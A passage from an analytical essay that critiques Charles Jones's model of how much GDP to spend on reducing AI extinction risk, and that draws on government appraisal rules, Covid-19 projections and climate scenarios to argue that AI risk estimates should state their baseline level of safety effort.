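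δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · exp(−αNx)

The term exp(−αNx) equals 1 when nobody spends anything and shrinks towards 0 as spending rises.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| δ(x) | Probability of extinction if people spend x | – |
| x | Spending per person, as a share of income, throughout the period | Jones solves for the best value |
| δ0 | Probability of extinction with zero mitigation (spending to reduce the risk) | 1% |
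| φ | Share of the risk that unlimited spending would remove | 0.5 |
| N | Number of people who each spend x | 1, by choice of units |
| α | How quickly spending removes the removable risk | 6.93 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 0.5 |
| T | Years until the catastrophe happens or the danger passes | 10 |

Jones calculates α from ξ and T: αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ) = −10 × ln(0.5) ≈ 6.93. With these values, half of the 1% risk would remain however much people spent. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years, or one year's GDP in total, would halve the rest, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%.

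### The best budget

Jones weighs the lower risk against the consumption people give up to pay for it. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of an average person's consumption. Jones lowers this to about 120 years after discounting, because in ten years a 40-year-old will have fewer years left to lose. His baseline gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue, without appealing to longtermism, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

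The best budget in Jones's baseline is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. If δ0 is 0.5% instead of 1%, the best budget is 8.3%. Making money more effective can raise or lower the best budget. It is 7.2% if spending a year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk and 15.8% if it removes half, but only 12.5% if it removes four-fifths, because less money is then needed to remove most of that risk.

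Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with randomly chosen inputs. Over 10 million runs, with δ0 anywhere from 0 to 2%, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. Allowing δ0 to be as high as 10% raised the average to 20.7%.

Spending nothing is best when the first dollar isn't worth its cost, since on this curve every later dollar achieves less than the first. Jones's approximate condition is

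ξ × T × W < 1

W is the expected loss of life from the removable part of the risk, valued in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. The left side would fall to 0.6 if either φ or ξ were a fifth as large, and to 0.3 if δ0 were 0.1%. In all three cases the best budget would be zero.

### Ten years of benefits and one year of costs

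The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with W. If W is 0.6, people should pay at most 0.6 of a year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

In slides presented in August 2025, Jones describes the baseline as one in which spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is worth 120 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.3 of a year's GDP, less than a third of what it would cost.

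The calculation seems to include the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including all ten years of cost removes T from the condition, which becomes ξ × W < 1. In the baseline, the left side is then 0.3, so the best budget for a 1% risk is zero.

Jones's budgets still apply to larger risks. Multiplying the cost by ten has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten, so the 8.3% budget is now best for a risk of 5%, and the 15.8% budget for a risk of 10%. The median answer to the general question in the AI Impacts survey, which Jones cites as background, was 5%. Someone who accepts that figure and Jones's other values can therefore justify a very large budget.

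The paper has since become a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). In the published abstract, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. The main change is that he now places the danger in "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. Gilson (2026) reports that in January 2026 Jones still gave an average of about 8% of GDP and said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

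### Which risk is 1%?

Before the full calculation, Jones gives a quick one:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × V

Here s is the share of GDP spent on mitigation and V is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones calculates 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which suggests spending at least 1.8% of GDP. The 1% in this calculation is δ(x), the risk at the actual level of spending. When he calibrates the model two pages later, the 1% is δ0, the risk if people spend nothing.

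Neither the 1% risk nor the elasticity was measured. In slides from July 2025, Jones used a risk of 0.1% and an elasticity of 0.1, which give the same 1.8%. Strictly, the formula holds only at the best budget, where his curve implies a risk of 0.67% and an elasticity of 0.275. This much higher elasticity is the main reason his full calculation gives 15.8% instead of 1.8%.

The expert survey can't settle which meaning is right, because none of its questions were about zero mitigation. The mortality figure in Jones's comparison with Covid-19 includes the effect of mitigation. He points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but the 0.3% reflects deaths that happened despite the lockdowns, and the risk without them would have been higher.

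To test whether the change of baseline matters, we can treat 1% as the risk after people have spent some share of GDP for ten years, and work backwards to δ0. If they spent 1% of GDP, the remaining share of the original risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × exp(−0.0693) = 0.967, so δ0 is 1% divided by 0.967, or about 1.03%. The last column shows the best budget by Jones's method, without the correction for ten years of costs.

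| Yearly spending at which the risk is 1% | δ0 | Best budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 0.01% of GDP | 1.0003% | 15.8% |
| 1% of GDP | 1.03% | 16.2% |
| 10% of GDP | 1.33% | 18.9% |
| Unlimited | 2% | 23.2% |

The world now spends very roughly $3 billion a year on AI safety, about 0.01% of American GDP. Zero spending and current spending are therefore almost the same baseline in this model, so Jones's change of meaning barely affects his result. Choosing 1% instead of the survey's 5% affects it far more.

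### Forecasters who expect effort to halve the risk

The two baselines are so close because Jones assumes that it takes a lot of money to reduce risk. The best budget in his model would cost the United States about $4.9 trillion a year and remove a third of the risk. Ord expected humanity's response to halve existential risk as a whole, and Shah supposed that longtermists alone would halve the risk from misaligned AI, but neither was picturing spending on that scale.

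With φ at 0.5, halving the risk takes unlimited spending. If money could in principle remove all of the risk, so that φ is 1, halving it takes 10% of GDP for ten years:

| φ | ξ | Yearly spending that halves the risk in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Unlimited |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 14.2% of GDP |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.5% |

Even at the highest effectiveness that Jones allowed in his simulations, shown in the bottom row, halving the risk takes about $470 billion a year. Even with φ at 1, α would have to be about a thousand times his baseline value for $3 billion a year to halve the risk, and about a hundred times for $30 billion. Anyone who expects a few billion dollars a year to halve the risk therefore disagrees with Jones about effectiveness by a factor of hundreds or more.

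If α really is a thousand times larger, φ is 1 and the risk without spending is 1%, the best budget is about 0.1% of GDP, or $30 billion a year, counting all ten years of cost. This is less than a hundredth of Jones's figure, because a little spending would remove nearly all of the risk, but it is still ten times what the world spends today. Under Jones's own assumption about effectiveness, with the full cost counted, a 1% risk would justify no spending.

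Some of the gap may come from Jones and Ord counting effort differently. Ord's expected response includes laws, caution and restraint, some of which require little spending. A regulator who blocks one dangerous release might prevent more harm than a large research budget. Jones counts lost output as spending, since he treats the lockdowns that way, but a rule could greatly reduce the risk with little loss of output. The two also differ in scope, since Jones models extinction within about a decade, while Ord's estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe over a century.

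In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks whether mitigation can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect that pace. In Jones's model, income grows by the same amount whatever people spend on safety, so a world with zero mitigation still gets all of AI's economic benefits. But customers might not buy systems that nobody had tried to make reliable. Lashkari also puts American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so Jones's best safety budget would be about 16 times that investment.

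### Does cheap early research break the curve?

Jones's curve is almost straight near zero spending, with the hundredth billion dollars a year removing about 98% as much risk as the first. This shape rules out the possibility that a few inexpensive discoveries, such as a general way to detect deception, would remove much of the risk.

Early work on asteroid defence seems to have achieved a lot for little money. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) puts the yearly risk of a collision that would destroy all or much of the United States at about 2.4 in a million "absent mitigation efforts". Her rough guess is that American planetary defence has permanently halved this risk for at most $3 billion, about a ten-thousandth of one year's GDP. In Jones's baseline, it takes a whole year's GDP to halve just the removable part of the risk from AI. On her figures,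 an estimate of asteroid risk that assumes no effort would be about twice as high as one that assumes present effort.

Chevalier cautions that the technology for deflecting asteroids is much better defined than anything available for AI. NASA had a clear goal, and in 2022 it tested its method by changing the path of a harmless asteroid. AI safety researchers don't agree on which methods would work against a system more capable than they are, and they can't run a comparable test in advance.

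Ordinary diminishing returns wouldn't close the gap between Jones's estimate and the forecasters'. In his model of an AI company, Gan assumes that dedicated safety computing has square-root returns, so quadrupling it only doubles the learning it produces. Suppose Jones's curve had square-root returns too, and a full year's GDP still removed half of the removable risk. Spending at today's level for ten years would then remove about 1% of the total risk, compared with 0.03% on his original curve. To remove half of the total risk, the first few billion dollars would have to reduce risk far more than a square-root curve allows.

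Gan also assumes that half of the learning in his baseline needs no dedicated computing, because a company learns from studying the systems it has already released. A world with no safety budget therefore still gets better at safety in his model. He chose the productivity of safety research to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project that a stricter regime could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and he treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause. Because Gan built this nearly twofold gap into his model, it isn't independent evidence that effort halves the risk. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and concludes that a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a deadline for development only by ruling out very low values.

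If early research is as cheap as the forecasters' figures suggest, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose the risk is 10% with no spending, the first $3 billion a year halves it to 5%, and Jones's curve describes the effect of any further spending. A government deciding how much to add should start from 5%, which makes the best budget 8.3% of GDP once all ten years of cost are counted. If it started from 10% because the formula uses the risk at zero spending, it would choose 15.8% and spend about $2.3 trillion a year too much.

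The model's risk curve also never rises as safety spending increases. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that spending a third of 1% of GDP on safety, or about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (factors of ten) fears that so much money could make the danger worse. The commenter points out that many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it. If they are right about some of the work, removing all of it might not raise the risk much, and δ0, the risk at zero spending, could even be lower than today's risk.

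The curve also doesn't distinguish between people who pay and people who don't. Jones models a single representative person, so nobody can spend less when somebody else spends more. Chevalier expects some countries to rely on research paid for by others, and says that if the United States accepted costly limits on AI, others might speed up. An American budget of $100 billion could then add much less than $100 billion to the world's total.

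## How should an estimate state its baseline?

AI forecasters have no agreed way of stating a baseline, which is why Jones could use 1% to mean both the risk with no spending and the risk at actual spending. Government economists do, because they must say what a proposed rule or project would change. Epidemiologists and climate researchers have publicly disputed baselines.

### What governments require

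American federal agencies estimate the costs and benefits of regulations by following Circular A-4, a guide from the Office of Management and Budget. The office issued the guide in 2003 and updated it in 2023. It rescinded the update in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

Under the 2003 circular, the baseline is the agency's best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed rule. The agency has to consider how markets will develop, which other rules will change and how well companies will comply with existing rules. It may assume that the future will resemble the present, but it must then include the future effects of current policies. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice between them makes a large difference, the agency should consider calculating the results against more than one. The circular's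 baseline is close to an excluded-group baseline that leaves out only the agency's new rule.

When a rule repeats an existing law, its estimated effect depends on whether the baseline includes that law. If Congress orders factories to install filters and an agency then writes a rule requiring the same thing, the rule achieves nothing compared with a world that has the law, but a great deal compared with a world that has neither. The 2003 circular tells agencies to use the world before the law as the baseline for such rules. If an agency can separate out the choices that were its own, it may also assess those against a post-statutory baseline, which includes the law but not the rule. The 2023 draft let agencies use the post-statutory baseline even when a rule mostly restates the law (Hay and Xie 2023). New York's RAISE Act raises the same issue because many of its duties resemble those in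 California's law, so it adds little if the baseline includes that law and much more if it doesn't.

The British equivalent is the Treasury's Green Book, a guide to appraising public projects and policies. Its 2022 edition requires every appraisal to include "business as usual", the continuation of current arrangements without the proposal. Officials must include this option even if nobody would accept it in practice, because it is the baseline for comparing the other options. The guide also distinguishes business as usual from doing nothing. For example, a hospital that decides against a new roof still has to pay for patching the old one.

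AI forecasters could adopt the American practice of using a second baseline when the choice of baseline matters. The rest of the guidance is harder to borrow. An agency analyzes one proposal with a written text, so it knows what to leave out of the baseline, but "additional safety effort" covers thousands of decisions by companies, donors and governments, and no document lists them.

### The Covid-19 projection

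On March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. These figures assumed that governments imposed no controls and that people didn't change their behavior on their own, which the report described as unlikely. The report also gave projections for several sets of measures. Isolating the sick and protecting the elderly, for example, might halve the number of deaths.

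Nine days later, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths might stay below 20,000 with the restrictions then in force. Some commentators thought he had retreated from his estimate of 510,000. Ferguson replied that his estimate for an epidemic without controls had not changed and that the lower figure assumed a lockdown. The United Kingdom eventually recorded more than 200,000 deaths. That total can't be used to check the 510,000 estimate, because neither governments nor the public behaved as the estimate assumed.

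The projection is also a poor measure of what lockdowns achieved, because it leaves out voluntary caution as well as legal restrictions. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data to study visits to American businesses in spring 2020. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall. Suppose a country would have 500,000 deaths if nobody reacted, 300,000 if people were cautious without any orders, and 100,000 with both caution and orders. The orders then save 200,000 lives, but someone who compared the outcome with the first figure would credit the orders with saving 400,000.

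A zero-effort estimate of AI catastrophe can lead to two mistakes if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Critics may say the forecast was wrong. Safety researchers may claim credit for the whole difference between the forecast and the outcome, including the part that came from ordinary debugging and pressure from frightened customers.

But the Imperial team could build its extreme case from measurements. It estimated from early outbreaks that about 0.9% of infected people would die, and in its model 81% of the population caught the virus. For 65 million people, that gives about 470,000 deaths, close to the model's more detailed result. AI forecasters have no such death rate. The virus was also the same whether or not people took precautions, whereas people who took no precautions with AI would probably build different systems.

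### "Business as usual" in climate research

RCP8.5 is one of four standard scenarios that climate researchers adopted around 2010. The 8.5 is the extra heat, in watts per square meter, that the atmosphere would trap by 2100. The scenario has no climate policy, but also a large population, slow technological progress and heavy use of coal. Many studies called it "business as usual".

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to the name in *Nature* in 2020. They wrote that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future and would require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. It leads to warming of nearly 5°C by 2100, compared with about 3°C under the policies of the time. A treaty that limited warming to 2°C would therefore prevent about 3 degrees of warming if the baseline is RCP8.5, but only about 1 degree if the baseline is those policies.

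Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario later that year. They found that its total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real figure, and they considered it a good guide until about 2050. Others value it as a stress test, because large warming makes the effects easier to study and because natural feedbacks could add to human emissions. These are good reasons to use the scenario, but they don't make it a prediction of what will happen if policy stays the same.

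The dispute shows that "no new policy" doesn't determine a future. The designers also had to choose a population, a price for solar panels and a supply of coal, and some of those choices later proved poor. A forecaster who holds AI safety effort constant makes similar choices about the pace of AI development and who leads it, so two forecasts can assume the same safety effort and still describe very different worlds.

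Climate researchers have an advantage in arguing about such choices because they can compare a scenario's emissions with measured ones every year. Safety effort has no common unit. Headcount, spending and the number of laws can move in different directions, so people could disagree for years about whether the world had departed from a frozen-effort baseline.

### Should people stop asking for p(doom)?

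Yudkowsky's complaint that p(doom) should be conditional on action is one of five in the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”*. He also argues that people with the same number may have very different pictures of the world, as Nina and Petra do, that forcing rough intuitions into a probability can distort them, and that most people lack the training to express one meaningfully. Finally, he complains that people use the number socially, like an astrological sign, which doesn't help anyone think calmly about the facts behind it. Stating a baseline deals with the first complaint and a risk schedule reduces the second, but neither does much about the other three.

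A reader, Orthonormal, replied that Yudkowsky had helped to start the habit himself, in an essay that described humanity's chances of success in terms of remote log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithms of the odds, so halving the odds of doom is the same size of step from any starting point. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting for changes in the log-odds and never gave an absolute number. People can indeed agree that a project would halve the odds of doom while disagreeing about what the odds are now.

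A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* worries that an estimate with no stated conditions encourages fatalism. People may treat the risk as fixed, like a physical constant, although it could change dramatically depending on what they do. For example, it might be much lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that the question still has some use. People who know the term can work out slightly faster where each stands and what they disagree about. But the post doesn't recommend spreading the term, partly because people may hesitate to hold or share unusual beliefs once they can easily see which beliefs the people around them accept.

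Instead of asking for a p(doom), Yudkowsky would ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" "Nothing" is an acceptable answer. The answer can show which policy a forecaster thinks is needed and what that depends on, which a p(doom) does not. For example, one reader would want a permanent global halt, enforced by a treaty between China and the United States, if building AGI requires far more computing power than today's best models use. If it takes only a few simple ideas and a training run costing less than $50 million, the reader thinks that perhaps no policy would be enough.

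Others found the question unclear. The reader 1a3orn, who asked "Whose policy?", also asked why there should be a single policy, when several that are inadequate alone might be enough together. Someone answered that a set of policies could count as one. The word "necessary" is still a problem, because if either a treaty or a technical breakthrough would be enough, neither is necessary.

Another objection is that policies change the probability of extinction by degrees, so it is unclear whether a policy that "prevents" extinction must reduce the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. On Nina's schedule, a limit of 50% requires no policy, because that is her estimate of the risk with zero effort. A limit of 10% requires a large increase in effort, and nothing on the schedule gets the risk down to 1%. Her answer to Yudkowsky's question would therefore depend almost entirely on a limit that the question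 doesn't specify.

One defender of the question compared this objection to asking for the exact probability that a new hinge will fix a door, when the point is to find out what is wrong with the door. Someone replied that doors are much easier to predict than history. A person in 1920 could not have reliably named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France within 50 years, but could have said which policies would favor peace.

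Participants also proposed thresholds, such as a risk no higher than the background risk of nuclear war, or a risk low enough that preventing extinction from AI would no longer be civilization's top priority. One participant recalled Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution that left at most a 50% chance of doom, but couldn't find the source. These thresholds are far apart, so a shared policy question can hide disagreements just as p(doom) does.

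A third proposal keeps the probabilities but makes them conditional on the facts about misalignment, which nobody yet knows, and on the strategy people use to reduce the risk. The person who suggested it constantly has to decide whether to work on futures that resemble Plan A or Plan D, and needs to know how much an action would lower the risk in each. The earlier example has this form, with added effort lowering the risk from 60% to 30% if the problem is hard and from 10% to 5% if it is easy. Someone choosing a project can see from those four numbers where effort helps most, but not from the overall risk of about 21%.

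This proposal seems the most useful of the three for people who work on the problem. It also avoids the trouble with the condition "present techniques", which drew the objection that nobody will build superintelligence that way. Much of that trouble comes from readers mistaking an extreme case for the expected one, as with RCP8.5. Readers are less likely to make that mistake when the forecaster puts the estimate next to one for a likelier strategy.

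### A form for stating an estimate

A complete statement of the baseline needs seven items, and some published conditions come close. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* uses the condition "essentially no growth from here" in the fields focused on misaligned AI. This specifies whose effort stops growing and from when, but not how anyone else would react. The table applies the seven items to an invented sentence, "Without additional safety effort, there is a 30% chance that AI causes a catastrophe."

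| Item | What the sentence leaves open | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction, AI takeover or a very costly accident | AI takeover |
| Period | Ten years, a century or forever | Before 2035 |
| Date of the freeze | When effort starts to count as additional | December 31, 2026 |
| Whose effort, and how measured | One community's or everyone's; money, people or rules | Everyone's: the number of people working on AI safety, and the laws in force |
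| What may still react | Whether anyone responds to accidents or new tools | Companies fix ordinary bugs, safety staff use better AI tools, and governments use the powers they already have |
| Imposed or observed | Whether the freeze is also evidence about how dangerous AI is | Imposed |
| A second point on the risk schedule | How much difference effort makes | 20% with four times as many people by the end of 2030 |

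The forecaster could then write:

> If the number of people working on AI safety and the laws on AI were frozen as of December 31, 2026, I would put the chance of AI takeover before 2035 at 30%. In this scenario, companies would still fix ordinary bugs, safety staff would use better AI tools as they arrived, and governments would use their existing powers after accidents. If the number of people working on AI safety instead quadrupled by the end of 2030 and the laws stayed frozen, I would put the chance at 20%.

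The word "suppose" and the unexplained "something" show that the freeze is an assumption, so readers shouldn't infer that effort stalled because AI turned out to be safe. Only the number of people changes in the second estimate, so the 10-point difference is an estimate of what more staff would achieve. Fourfold growth in four years is roughly the rate at which the field grew between 2022 and 2025, so readers can also treat the 20% as an estimate of what happens if staff numbers keep growing at that rate.

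The exact date also matters because a freeze one day later would include New York's RAISE Act, and anyone updating the estimate will need to know whether to count the act.

Few people will repeat a statement this long. A headline could say "30% risk of AI takeover by 2035 with today's safety effort, 20% with four times the staff" and leave the other conditions to the article. If there is room for only one condition, it should be the level of effort, because readers have to guess that most often.

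### The cost of more conditions

Each added condition gives respondents more to estimate. A survey that asked about four levels of effort, three outcomes and two periods would need 24 numbers from each person. Many people would give up, and those who finished might produce the later answers by subtracting a few points from the earlier ones. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer even one number, because he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and thought that the habit of asking for offhand figures makes them seem more important than they are.

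Detailed conditions also make a forecast harder to test. If an estimate depends on three independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all three will hold is one in eight. A forecast that assumes an imposed freeze can't be tested directly, since nobody is going to impose one. Forecasters who want a track record should therefore publish an all-things-considered estimate as well, which specifies an outcome and a period but no condition about effort.

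A range can be easier to give than a precise figure, and *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”* recommends that most people use one. It still prefers numbers to words such as "probably", which people use differently. A forecaster might say 20–40% with safety effort frozen and 10–30% with four times the safety staff. The forecaster can believe that more staff would lower the risk even though these ranges overlap, because whatever makes AI more dangerous than expected would probably raise the risk in both cases. It helps to state the expected difference separately, for example "about 10 points lower".

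Researchers can learn a good deal about baselines without asking any respondent more questions. The AI Impacts survey already gave respondents different versions of the extinction question. A future survey could ask half its respondents the usual question and ask the other half the same question with one added sentence, such as "Assume that the number of people working on AI safety stays at its current level." If the two halves gave similar answers, most respondents would either already be picturing something close to today's effort or expect extra staff to make little difference. A large gap would mean that the wording matters and that the usual question needs a condition.
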